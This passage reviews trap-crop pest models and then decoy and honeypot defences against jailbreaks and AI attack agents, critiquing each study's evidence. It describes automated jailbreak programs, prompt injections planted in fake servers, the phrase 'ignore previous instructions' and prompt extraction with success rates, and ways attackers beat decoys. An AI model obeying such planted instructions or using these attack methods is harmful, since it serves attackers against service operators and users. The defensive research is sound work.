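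In 2012, Holden and colleagues concluded that retaining pests mattered more than attracting them, and that once a trap plant was fairly attractive, making it more so did little. *Modeling pest dynamics in trap cropping to improve yield* (Holden, 2026) revises this. In its well-mixed model, the ratio of pests on the trap crop to pests on the main crop is *an* × *dC* / *dT*, where *a* is the trap plant's attractiveness and *dT* is the rate at which pests leave it. Making the trap plant five times as attractive has the same effect as making pests five times less likely to leave it. In the worked example, either change cuts the share of pests on the main crop from 29 to 7 per cent.

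Holden attributes the earlier emphasis on retention mainly to how the model defined its quantities. Attractiveness is a ratio with no upper limit, while retention is a probability that cannot exceed 1, so a fivefold drop in departures can look like a gain of only eight percentage points. But attraction and retention are equivalent only if pests mix freely. Where trap plants are isolated, the minimum level of pests on the main crop can be lowered by better retention but not by greater attraction, so the older advice still holds for a thinly planted trap crop.

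Retention is also easier for a grower to change than attraction. A trap plant's appeal to the pest is more or less fixed once the grower has chosen it, but the grower can still keep insects from returning to the main crop by spraying the plant, vacuuming it or putting sticky traps in it.

### Measuring retention in the field

In 2012, Holden and colleagues knew of no study that measured retention directly, and of only two that measured something close to it. Two later studies followed individual stink bugs.

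Cabrera Walsh, Dimeglio and colleagues (2015), in *Marking and retention of harlequin bug, Murgantia histrionica*, studied a stink bug that feeds on cabbage and its relatives. They released 200 bugs in the middle of a ring of eight collard plants, four of them baited with a synthetic version of the bug's pheromone. After four days they had found 52 bugs on the baited plants and none on the others. They then put 12 marked bugs on each of ten baited collards and checked the plants every morning. The marked bugs stayed an average of 3.15 days on baited plants and 3 days on unbaited ones, so the bait attracted bugs but did not make them stay significantly longer.

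The bugs left at a constant rate, and crowding had no measurable effect on how fast they left. Both findings match what Holden and colleagues assumed, at least for this insect at these densities. The number of bugs on the plants peaked at an average of about 36 and then tended to fall. Cabrera Walsh and colleagues conclude that growers would have to kill the bugs by the time they reach that density, before they move onto the crop.

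Blaauw, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring host plant selection and retention of Halyomorpha halys*, used radar to track tagged stink bugs in the same mixture of sunflower and sorghum used in the pepper trial. The bugs stayed 1.5 times as long in the trap crop as in the peppers and moved about half as much. Blaauw and colleagues consider this promising, but in the formula a stay 1.5 times as long has no more effect than a trap plant 1.5 times as attractive. In the worked example, that alone would lower the share of pests on the main crop from 29 to 21 per cent, much less than a fivefold change would. This may partly explain why the trap crop held so many bugs but did so little to protect the fruit.

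### What the successful systems did with the pests

Holden and colleagues could review 14 successful trap-crop systems in detail. In 11 of them, the pests were removed from the trap crop or made harmless there. Growers sprayed the trap crop in seven systems, vacuumed it in one and cut it in another. In a tenth system, the trap plant increased the number of pests killed by parasites.

The eleventh used disease-resistant plants to control a virus that insects carry. The insects lost the virus while feeding on the resistant plants, so it no longer mattered whether they moved on to the main crop. This case is unusual because the trap crop protected its neighbours without having to hold the pest.

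Two of the other successes gave the trap crop much more land than usual. One used sunflowers planted around soybeans, and the other protected lettuce from lygus bugs. With so many trap plants, an insect that leaves one has a good chance of landing on another.

The tally fits the model well, but it covers only successes. Many failed systems may also have included spraying, and without a count of those, we cannot tell how much removing pests improves the odds. Spraying also kills pests that would otherwise have bred, a separate benefit from keeping them off the main crop. For an AI service, the nearest equivalent would be to ban attackers while a decoy occupies them, although a banned user, unlike a dead insect, can return by opening another account.

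### What the model leaves out

Insects in the 2012 model do not breed, die, learn or arrive from outside. The probabilities never change, so an insect that has just left a trap plant is as likely as any other to choose one again. Holden and colleagues argue that these simplifications favour attraction, and that retention would matter even more in a more realistic model. If pests breed in a trap crop, their young can spread into the main crop, and crowding or damage may drive insects off the trap plants. Leaving out learning is easier to justify when modelling beetles than when modelling people who attack AI services.

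Breeding appears to matter. Fenoglio, Videla and Morales (2017), in *Evaluating trap cropping strategies for insect pest control through simulation models*, built a simulation that includes reproduction. Holden reports that, in their results, a trap crop on less than 10 per cent of the field had a negligible effect when pests bred freely, unless growers added another control such as insecticide on the trap plants.

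Leaving out pest deaths is more of a problem, because most of the successful systems killed pests. Ahmed, Tahat and colleagues include deaths in *Insect movement and spatial dynamics determine trap crop effectiveness*, which simulates a field 100 metres long with a trap crop on the last 20 metres. The simulated insects tend to keep going in the same direction, take shorter steps inside the trap crop, and can leave the field and return. In the standard version, an insect has a 10 per cent chance of being removed each time it enters the trap crop, and a 20 per cent chance for each full day it stays.

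Attraction alone did not guarantee control in this model either. Unless the insects slowed down inside the trap crop, many crossed it too quickly for the daily risk to have much effect. The attraction's range mattered as well as its strength. More insects left the main crop when they could sense the trap crop from anywhere in the field than when they responded to it mainly near the boundary.

One of the simulations also shows that a low insect count on the main crop can be misleading. After 30 days, the version in which no insects were killed inside the trap crop had the fewest on the main crop, although the differences between versions were small. In that version, more insects had survived crossing the trap crop and wandered out of the field, and they could still return. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count removed insects separately from those that are only somewhere else.

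### How much land to give the trap crop

A larger trap crop catches more pests but leaves less land for the cash crop. Holden (2025), in *Optimal trap cropping investments to maximize agricultural yield*, works out the best compromise for a simple case in which the trap crop produces nothing to sell and a fixed number of pests mix freely and are equally likely to leave either crop. In the simplest version, damage rises in proportion to the number of pests on each plant.

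Let *t* be the share of land under the trap crop and β the share of the harvest that pests would destroy if there were no trap crop. As a share of what the whole field would yield without pests, the harvest is then:

1 − *t* − β*P*

The grower loses the harvest from *t*, the share of land given to the trap crop, but gains the harvest saved by the fall in *P*. Holden assumes a typical loss of 40 per cent without pesticides, so a field with no trap crop yields 60 per cent of its potential. Giving a tenth of the land to a trap plant five times as attractive as the main crop raises the yield to 64 per cent. If the trap plant is only twice as attractive, the yield falls to 57 per cent, and the grower would do better without the trap crop.

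The share of land that gives the largest harvest is:

*t* = (√(β*a*) − 1) / (*a* − 1)

The first small strip of trap crop displaces an equal area of main crop and saves β*a* times that area, so the best share is zero whenever β*a* is 1 or less. With 40 per cent of the harvest at risk, a trap plant has to be more than about two and a half times as attractive as the main crop to be worth planting. A preference that shows up clearly in a choice test could still be weaker than that.

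Above that threshold, the best share rises quickly to about 11 per cent, for a plant eight times as attractive, and then slowly falls. Moderately attractive plants need the most land because they protect the crop only when there are many of them. In one choice test, 98 per cent of whiteflies settled on eggplant rather than poinsettia, which makes eggplant 49 times as attractive. The best share for eggplant is 7 per cent, which raises the harvest to 84 per cent of its potential. Holden also tried two curved relationships in which the first few pests do the most damage, and the best share for eggplant was about 8 per cent. The best share was between 5 and 20 per cent in most of the combinations he tested.

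Holden's 2026 model adds retention. If *q* is the chance of leaving a trap plant divided by the chance of leaving a main-crop plant, the best share becomes:

*t* = (√(β*qa*) − *q*) / (*a* − *q*)

If pests threaten the whole harvest and the trap plant is ten times as attractive as the main crop, the best share of trap crop is 24 per cent when pests leave both crops equally readily. It falls to 13.7 per cent when they are only a quarter as likely to leave the trap crop. For a trap plant 100 times as attractive, the best share falls from 9 to 4.8 per cent.

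A fourfold improvement in retention therefore roughly halves the land needed for the trap crop. Holden's summary describes a larger reduction, from 20–30 per cent of the land to about 5 per cent, but by the formula no single trap plant would achieve it, because the higher figures are for moderately attractive plants and the lowest is for an extremely attractive one. The difference matters in practice because, according to Holden, many growers will give up at most 5 to 10 per cent of their land.

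Better retention raises the harvest more than it reduces the land needed for the trap crop. With 40 per cent of the harvest at risk and a trap plant ten times as attractive as the main crop, the same fourfold improvement in retention raises the harvest from 71 to 83 per cent of its potential, but lowers the best share of land for the trap crop only from 11 to 8 per cent.

These figures assume that the trap crop does not bring in extra pests, although the turnip rape in the cage experiment probably did. If some of the extra insects move on to the main crop, the harvest will be smaller than the formula predicts.

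The formula also gives the same percentage for a greenhouse bench and a 50-hectare field, because it treats every plant as within reach of every pest. Holden considers this assumption most plausible for greenhouses.

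## Decoy replies inside a chat service

A farmer who plants a trap crop has to hope that pests will find it, but a chat service writes the answer to every message, so it can send a decoy to any user it suspects. It can do this only for the attacks it notices, because in most designs a filter or the model itself has to flag a request before a decoy replaces the usual refusal.

Decoy replies are meant to have two effects. A person who gets an encouraging answer may reveal more in the next message, and a program that searches for jailbreaks may count the decoy as a success and stop.

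### A bait question and a filter

The guardrail that Wu and colleagues described in October 2025 combines a filter on the main model's answers with a smaller "bait" model that adds a probing question. The bait model assigns each incoming message to one of 13 sensitive subjects, such as malware or self-harm, then estimates which stage of a harmful activity the message is closest to. For example, a question about how something was invented suggests creation, while a question about channels and audiences suggests dissemination. The model uses the subject and stage to write a follow-up question on the user's subject, without procedures, quantities or lists of tools. Wu and colleagues built the bait model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on user prompts paired with probing questions.

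The filtered answer stays readable and on topic, so an attacker may think they got part of what they wanted. Over the next few turns, a judge model checks whether the user follows the bait, asks for finer detail or words requests evasively.

Wu and colleagues report that the system stopped 98.05 per cent of attacks, against 19.96 per cent for GPT-4o with only its own defences. The test used ActorAttack, a program that conducts jailbreaks over several turns, and MHJ, a public set of such jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues do not state how many attacks they ran and describe the paper as a simple preprint with no large-scale measurements.

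MHJ contains no harmless requests, so the result doesn't measure how the honeypot affects honest users. Wu and colleagues define their success rate to count both attacks blocked and harmless requests let through, but here it is only the share of attacks blocked. A service that refused every message would score 100 per cent, which is higher than the honeypot's score.

The result also doesn't show that the bait question helped, because the filter might have stopped most of the attacks by itself. Wu and colleagues would have had to run the filter without the bait to find out.

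Their score for the bait's attractiveness is easy to misread because it runs backwards: 0 means that the user clearly took the bait, and 1 means that the user ignored it. The reported 0.08 is therefore a good result, although the "user" was the attack program. A second score measures how usable the system's reply would be for causing harm, from 0 for safe to 1 for a working recipe, and the system scored 0.075. Wu and colleagues propose to combine the two as a harmonic mean:

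2*AF* / (*A* + *F*)

*A* is the attractiveness score and *F* is the usability score, and lower is better for both. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever either score is. A flat refusal contains nothing usable, so its *F* is 0 and its combined score is perfect even if it attracts nobody.

### Four agents in HoneyTrap

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the deception among four agents, which are language models with different written instructions. The Threat Interceptor gives vague replies after a short delay, which grows as an attack develops. The Misdirection Controller writes long, expert-sounding replies that seem close to the forbidden answer but contain nothing usable. The Forensic Tracker records each turn and reports which strategy the attacker seems to be using. The System Harmonizer reads the other agents' output and sets how far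 the deception should go.

One example conversation begins with a remark that politicians should be accountable and is meant to end in a defamatory article about a US president's heroin addiction. HoneyTrap estimated the probability of malice at 9 per cent after the first message, 34 per cent after the second and 55 per cent after the third. The third message asks only whether people should learn from past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, a question a history student could also ask.

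To test the system, Li and colleagues assembled 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations, each 3 to 10 turns long. The hostile ones used seven strategies, including role play, gradual changes of topic and arguments from false premises. A GPT-4 judge scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and an attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation scored 4 or more.

The headline result is a 68.77 per cent average cut in attack success. The comparison is with four other defences, some of them weak, and not with an unprotected model. Against the strongest alternative for each model, Li and colleagues report cuts of 37 to 64 per cent. Their results for each type of attack can be converted back into numbers of conversations:

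| Protected model | Successful attacks out of 100 with HoneyTrap | With the best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

The paper's averages differ slightly from these counts and make the advantage on the two GPT models look larger. A difference of two or three conversations in 100 could easily be due to chance. The gaps for Llama and Gemini are more convincing.

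The results also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues had a DeepSeek model and human annotators rescore a sample of the conversations. According to DeepSeek, 7 per cent of attacks succeeded against HoneyTrap and 2 per cent against Self-Reminder, a few sentences in the system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. The human annotators put the figures at 6 and 5 per cent. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success under every judge. Self-Reminder prevented harmful answers about as well as HoneyTrap, without any deception.

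Li and colleagues count an attacker as misled if at least one reply in the conversation scores exactly 2 on the harm scale. By this measure, HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53 to 67 per cent of conversations, about twice the rate of the best alternative. But the score describes only the reply, and the hostile messages came from a prepared set, so there was no attacker whose beliefs could change. A conversation can count as both a misled attacker and a successful attack if one reply scores 2 and another scores 4.

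The measure of attacker cost has a similar weakness. It counts the tokens (pieces of words) used over a conversation, and Li and colleagues report a 149 per cent increase. If the hostile messages are the same for every defence, most of the increase must come from longer replies. The Misdirection Controller's instructions call for excessive detail, which raises the score, and the provider has to pay to generate it. The agents also add 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange and cut the number of requests the service can handle by about a fifth.

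Li and colleagues also ran the system with fewer agents to see what each contributed. The Misdirection Controller alone misled more attackers and increased token use. Adding the System Harmonizer noticeably reduced successful attacks, and all four agents together performed best. But every version used deception. Without a version that paired the same detection with an ordinary refusal, we can't tell whether the decoys prevented more harm than detection alone.

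For the harmless conversations, Li and colleagues took 80 tasks from one standard benchmark and 20 from another, covering subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. The protected models averaged between 7.1 and 8.4 for helpfulness. Li and colleagues conclude that HoneyTrap did not reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it. They also do not report how often the system mistook a harmless conversation for an attack, and 100 conversations would be too few to rule out an error rate that matters in production.

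The test against an "adaptive attacker" used only single-message attacks. Li and colleagues rewrote the original harmful requests as elaborate prompts, using four of the seven strategies, and 2 to 17 per cent of these succeeded. This shows some protection against attacks that do not build up over several turns, but an attacker who sends only one message cannot notice a decoy and adapt.

The protected models were also old when the paper appeared in January 2026. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions dated from 2023, and the Gemini and Llama versions from 2024. Newer models differ in how often jailbreaks succeed against them and how well they detect jailbreaks, so the attack rates and the advantage over other defences may not hold for them.

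### Fake success for automated attackers

Many jailbreak attempts come from programs. In PAIR, a widely used example, one model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model revises the prompt. Such a program treats a refusal as a failure and tries something else, but a decoy that looks like success misleads it into counting a failed attempt as a success.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, work out how much this could help. In their worst case, every prompt would produce a harmful answer if the filter let it through. Let *m* be the chance that the filter misses one, and suppose for simplicity that the attacker's judge always recognises a real success. If the service refuses whenever the filter catches something, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent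 attempts is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

If a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one through. With more attempts, the attacker can bring that chance as close to 100 per cent as they like.

Now suppose that the service sends decoys instead, and that the attacker's judge mistakes a decoy for success with probability *g*. Among the answers that the judge accepts, the share that are real successes is:

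*m* / (*m* + *g*(1 − *m*))

If *g* is 0.7, only 7 per cent of the accepted answers are real. An attacker who checks one of them by hand will usually find a decoy, however long the program has been running.

The protection weakens quickly if attackers can check answers easily. An attacker who checks ten accepted answers has a 52 per cent chance of finding a real one, and one who checks 50 has a 97 per cent chance. Soosahabi and Namsani expect attackers to check few answers because checking takes skilled people time. They exclude cases in which an attacker can test every result directly and easily, so their argument applies better to a dubious chemical procedure than to a password that either works or doesn't.

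The researchers' own decoys open with a short passage that sounds willing to help and end with a follow-up question. To produce the middle, a program shuffles the words of the request, adds connecting words and has a model expand the result into about 200 words, which keeps the request's vocabulary but loses the task. In a test on 500 harmful requests, six judge models accepted 43 to 98 per cent of these decoys as harmful answers.

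Soosahabi and Namsani also ran three attack programs against two weakly protected models, with 50 harmful goals each. When the filter refused, GPTFuzz achieved 10 of its 50 goals on each model. When the filter sent decoys, it achieved one goal on one model and none on the other. PAIR fell from 5 successes on each model to none, and AutoDAN-Turbo fell from 3 on one model and 8 on the other to none on either. PAIR also stopped sooner, after 16 to 20 attempts on average instead of 41 to 45, usually because it had classified a decoy as a success. The test ended there, but a person who read the output could have restarted the program.

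ProAct, a similar system described in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), has been tested more widely. It acts only after the protected model refuses a request. A judge detects the refusal and passes a summary of the topic to a second model, which writes the fake answer. The second model never sees the request, so it is less likely to produce real instructions. One common trick is to say that the instructions follow in emoji or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and then supply a meaningless string. A third model checks whether the fake looks harmful enough and sends it back for revision if it doesn't.

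Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on every combination of six models, four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. With ProAct, attack success was below 5 per cent in 48 of the 96 combinations, although in some it was already that low without it. The largest drop was from 94 per cent to zero. The decoys worked least well against X-Teaming, a program that spreads its attack over a conversation. On one set of requests, X-Teaming's success against Llama 3 8B fell only from 95 to 74 per cent, perhaps because the early messages looked innocent and the model had nothing to refuse.

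Unlike Wu and colleagues, they also compared a filter alone with the same filter plus decoys. The benefit of adding decoys depended heavily on the attacking program. With only a filter on the output of GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 8 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the set of requests. Adding decoys reduced this to 0 to 2 per cent. Decoys helped much less against DAGR, which still succeeded 30 to 41 per cent of the time.

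Their evidence that refusals help attackers is weaker. In a sample of PAIR attacks on an input filter, 12 per cent had succeeded after one step and 100 per cent after five. But the sample appears to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, in which case the final figure had to be 100 per cent. They also did not compare PAIR with a program that kept trying without learning from the refusals.

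One of their experiments helps show whether small tests can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues had the budget to run most of the AIR-Bench tests on only 100 requests, but for one model, GPT-OSS, they also used all 3,817. ProAct cut X-Teaming's success rate from 89 to 11 per cent in the small sample and from 88.7 to 29.7 per cent in the full set. Zhao and colleagues say their conclusions still hold, and the decoys did remain useful. But the success rate with ProAct was nearly three times as high in the full set as in the small sample, even though the rates without it were almost identical. The larger test was also still a laboratory test with the same attack program.

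### What honest users would receive

Filters make mistakes, so some of the people who receive decoys will be honest. Soosahabi and Namsani reply that a refusal system would act on the same false alarms, because the same filter triggers both. The same number of people would be affected, but a decoy can do more harm to each of them. A nurse who is wrongly refused an answer about what dose of a drug is dangerous knows to look elsewhere, but one who receives a confident answer with nothing reliable in it may not realize they need to.

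Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effects on honest users, and they accept that a clear refusal is sometimes necessary as a warning or an explanation. They suggest that decoys may suit systems where software agents deal with one another and there is no human user to confuse. In a chatbot, a separate component could choose between a refusal and a decoy based on the filter's confidence and how serious the threat looks. That would limit the harm to honest users, but uncertain cases, including many skilful attacks, would still get ordinary refusals.

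Zhao and colleagues argue that ProAct does not make a model less useful because it acts only after the model has refused. As evidence, they report that two models scored exactly the same with and without ProAct on IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions such as keeping an answer to a certain length. A model rarely has reason to refuse such instructions, so the decoys would hardly ever have appeared. The test shows that ProAct does not affect users whom the model would have answered anyway. The test does not cover users whom the model wrongly refuses, who would get a meaningless string and an assurance that it contained the answer.

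A bait question sent to an honest user by mistake does little harm, since the user only has to explain what they want in one more turn, though Wu and colleagues have not tested how such users react. The meaningless strings in ProAct would waste more of a person's time, but few people would act on them. A plausible false fact is more dangerous because an honest reader has no more reason to doubt it than an attacker does.

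*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) provides the best evidence on that danger. It tests a defence for models that anyone can download, which attackers can edit to remove refusals. Russinovich trained models to behave normally until someone does this, and then to answer dangerous chemical and biological requests fluently but with a critical element wrong. In the seven models that passed the tests, 51 to 90 per cent of the answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. When a human expert marked the answers more strictly, the improvement attributable to the defence roughly halved. Attackers could also recover correct procedures by asking 64 times and combining the most common values. This worked for 8 per cent of the tested requests on one model and 63 per cent on another.

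As it stands, the method would not protect a chat service, because an ordinary jailbreak prompt does not trigger the false answers. Russinovich also checked whether the false answers were themselves dangerous, since a chemical procedure that fails to make a weapon can still injure the person who tries it, or the neighbours. The designers of the chat decoys did not test for this in the same way. In an audit, 6.9 per cent of the protected models' answers were rated as possibly increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models.

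Russinovich warns that innocent people could use an edited copy without knowing its history, and would require developers to disclose the defence when they release a model. No protected model has been released. A chat provider could likewise announce that some suspicious requests receive unreliable answers, but users still could not tell which answers to distrust. Researchers raised the same complaint about Anthropic's plan for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5.

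It is still unknown how often honest people would receive decoys, because the tests of the four chat systems used either no harmless requests or only ordinary ones. None used the harmless requests that most resemble misuse.

| System | Attacks tested | Harmless inputs | Who played the attacker | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Honeypot Guardrail (Wu and colleagues) | Not stated | None | ActorAttack, an automated program | No |
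| HoneyTrap (Li and colleagues) | 100 conversations, plus a set of single prompts | 100 conversations | Prepared messages | No |
| ProAct (Zhao and colleagues) | 50 to 100 requests per benchmark; 3,817 in one larger run | The IFEval benchmark | Four automated programs | No |
| Decoys by Soosahabi and Namsani | 50 goals per program and model | None | Three automated programs | No |

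## Fake endpoints, planted credentials and traps for AI agents

Unlike decoy replies, fake endpoints and planted credentials sit where honest users seldom go, so their alerts should be more reliable. Real attackers have also encountered some of them on the open internet.

### Fake AI servers on the open internet

Attackers can find a fake AI server even if its operator does nothing to publicize it. Ollama and similar programs listen on well-known ports, so a scanner can find them by trying one address after another, and search engines such as Shodan list exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel report that exploitation attempts begin within hours of a server appearing in those listings. The decoy records everything a visitor sends.

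Several groups have published counts from such decoys. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers imitation Ollama servers in the winter of 2025–26, when Cohen and Fogel were also running honeypots. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* covers decoys imitating Ollama and three other programs the following spring. Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days over the summer, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network.

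| Source | Period | Recorded activity | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Not stated |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Not stated |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was live and 31,000 requests for its list of models | More than 1,400 |
| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |

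Elzer and colleagues also cite HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five AI services. It logged 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days.

These totals are a poor measure of how many attackers there are, because a few automated sources send most of the traffic. Two addresses made 88 per cent of GreyNoise's sessions, all within eleven days. One of them is in a range that Cohen and Fogel tell defenders to block, so their company and GreyNoise may have counted the same actor. Two sources together sent about 44,000 requests to Zenity Labs' decoys. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical visitor sent two or three.

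Most visitors only checked whether the server worked and what it was running. In Elzer and colleagues' data, 79 per cent of requests were for information about the software or its models, and more than half of the prompts were simple sums. The most common message in GreyNoise's data was "hi", followed by a question about the number of US states. Someone who resells stolen access would make the same checks. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated offered models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent, and its operators usually tested a server two to eight hours after a scan found it.

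Other visitors wanted the machine or the secrets on it. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who installed cryptocurrency miners on honeypots. Some also looked for the master key in the memory of LiteLLM, a program that can hold a company's keys for several AI providers. One attacker hid a miner in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might overlook it. Visitors to Elzer and colleagues' decoys tried to read cloud credential files, and some tried to rewrite a model's instructions to make it ask its users for Bitcoin.

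Elzer and colleagues counted only 19 prompts asking the decoys for forbidden content, such as a methamphetamine recipe, among about 56,000 requests to use a model. Visitors also tried 501 times to download models with their refusals removed, so they may have been more interested in forbidden content than the prompts suggest. Visitors who got canned answers to their first few questions had little reason to ask a harmful one. The decoys provide almost no evidence about people who jailbreak commercial chat services.

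Fake endpoints have caught some people who needed a model for hacking. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators connected offensive tools to its decoys between March and May 2026. Two of the tools were frameworks for automated penetration testing, or probing a system for weaknesses. The third was a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals. A fake model could protect other people because a hacking tool connected to it gets no useful help until its operator finds another server.

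None of these counts measures attraction. Elzer and colleagues came closest to testing it when they compared a simple decoy with a more elaborate one. The two versions drew 1,799 and 1,859 addresses, and 69 per cent of visitors to the elaborate version made more than one request, against 63 per cent for the simple one. Better imitation therefore made little difference to how many visitors came or how many continued. The simple version received more than twice as many requests in total because a few automated sources contacted it so often.

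### When honest users reach a fake server

Elzer and colleagues accept that contact with a fake server may not be malicious, since research scanners contact every server they can find. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug hunters probably ran one of the two campaigns it recorded.

Resale creates a more serious problem. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an experiment in which researchers set up decoy relays, weakly protected services that pass requests on to AI models, on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then built the relays into their own services, and the relays processed about 2 billion tokens. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or machines, and contained 99 leaked credentials.

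Some of the people behind those sessions may have believed they were using an ordinary discount service. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which reposts an August 2026 account from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a similar case. Someone had listed a honeypot as part of a "free" AI service, and it received a real coding agent's session history and the contents of its file operations. The honeypot sent the agent no commands to run, but a malicious operator could have.

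In both cases, the decoy attracted an abuser who then sent other people to it. The defender ended up with strangers' secrets, and the logs mixed the abuser's traffic with that of customers who may have done nothing wrong. A laboratory test would not reveal this because it has no resellers or customers.

### Finding AI agents among scripts

The visitors to most fake servers are ordinary scripts, which repeat fixed steps. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, built a honeypot to find out how many visitors are AI agents, which can choose their next step. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a fake server that accepts SSH logins, the usual way to control a remote computer by typed commands. The server's welcome message, files and command output contain instructions for AI agents.

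A simple script ignores an instruction planted in a honeypot, while an agent may read it and obey. If a visitor obeys, the honeypot prompts it to reveal its original instructions. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives "What sound do cats make?" as an example of a question that a script could not answer. A human attacker could answer it too, so the second test is response time. In Reworr and Volkov's own trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read a question and type an answer. Ordinary scripts were even faster, averaging 0.67 seconds, so both tests are needed to identify an agent.

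An instruction presented as an important message redirected the test agents every time. The blunter "ignore previous instructions" worked 6 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the agent's design. Attempts to make agents reveal their original instructions succeeded in 40 per cent of trials.

Reworr and Volkov then put the honeypot on ten internet addresses, some with domain names that looked sensitive. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. Reworr and Volkov suspect that one of the eight was a human who happened to follow the planted instructions, because the visitor often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the live dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen of these, from only seven addresses, had passed the first test, and three had passed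 both.

The total of 16.6 million counts interactions, and the busiest address alone was responsible for 156,368 of them, so three in 16.6 million is not the share of attackers who used AI. The tests also miss criminals who have a model write an ordinary script, and any agent that refuses to follow planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist such instructions. The figures are also old for this subject. ARTEX, a free framework for running teams of attack agents, came out in July 2026, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August.

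*Say Shibboleth* proposes traps that work even if the agent ignores planted instructions. A fake service might require a written change record before it releases a credential. The agent writes one to get the credential, and a classifier compares the wording with samples from known models to identify the agent's model. In tests with 15 candidate models, combining this method with asking the agent to name its model gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time. All the agents tested ran on one of those 15 models, but a real attacker might use a different one.

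### Moving an attacking agent to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a defence that moves confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of a web application. First, two AI agents plan the decoys. One reads the application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to probe. The other designs fake pages, fake endpoints and planted credentials around those places, and automatic checks reject any decoy that would collide with a real page. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

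The router that then applies the plan is a fixed program, so it needs no model. A visitor who sends a known attack pattern or requests many pages that don't exist in a short time becomes a suspect. Touching a decoy or sending an attack to one of the predicted places confirms the suspicion. The copy has its own storage and a fake secret.

The researchers compared three conditions: no decoys, the fixed plan, and an augmented version in which a model also added new decoys during the attack and the router had extra rules for confirming attackers. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8, working alone, and ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model. Both had to break into applications with real published vulnerabilities, without being told what the vulnerabilities were. Forty tasks came from a public benchmark, and the researchers built 20 more that they had not used to design the defence. Each attacker's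 results include one run per task in each condition.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no decoys | Real target compromised, fixed plan | Real target compromised, augmented | Attack succeeded only on the copy (fixed plan, augmented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 benchmark tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14, 21 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12, 14 |

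In the ARTEX experiments, the attack succeeded on the copy in 61 of the 120 planned runs with decoys, and the real target stayed intact every time. The defence therefore diverted working attacks from the target rather than making them fail. Some runs were invalid, including nine of the 40 benchmark runs with the fixed plan, but none of the invalid runs recorded with that plan compromised the target.

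On the benchmark tasks with the fixed plan, the router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. But the planning agent identified the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When the agent missed it, the router still caught ARTEX, because ARTEX probed widely and touched something else. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a page that did not exist before it opened a decoy. An attacker who went straight to an unpredicted weakness might get through before the router could confirm anything.

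The decoys also gave ARTEX's operator false information. On 30 of the 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, and on 20 of those it had not broken into anything. Five of the 30 reports labelled another item as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in its 80 runs with decoys.

The experiment did not test whether the copy protected the target better than blocking would have, although a router that can identify an attacker after six requests could refuse the seventh. HoneyTrap's tests also lack this comparison. Deception may still be more useful than blocking if it keeps attackers from realising they need a new approach.

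The tests also simplified the router's task in two ways. Each attacker had its own entrance to the application, so the router did not have to sort requests by attacker. On a public website, an attacker who changed address could start again as a new visitor. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran a link-following program 117 times. The router marked it as suspicious in two runs and never confirmed it as an attacker. But unlike real users, the program did not log in, search or upload anything, and a real user wrongly confirmed as an attacker would have stayed on the fake application.

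### Planted credentials compared with repairs

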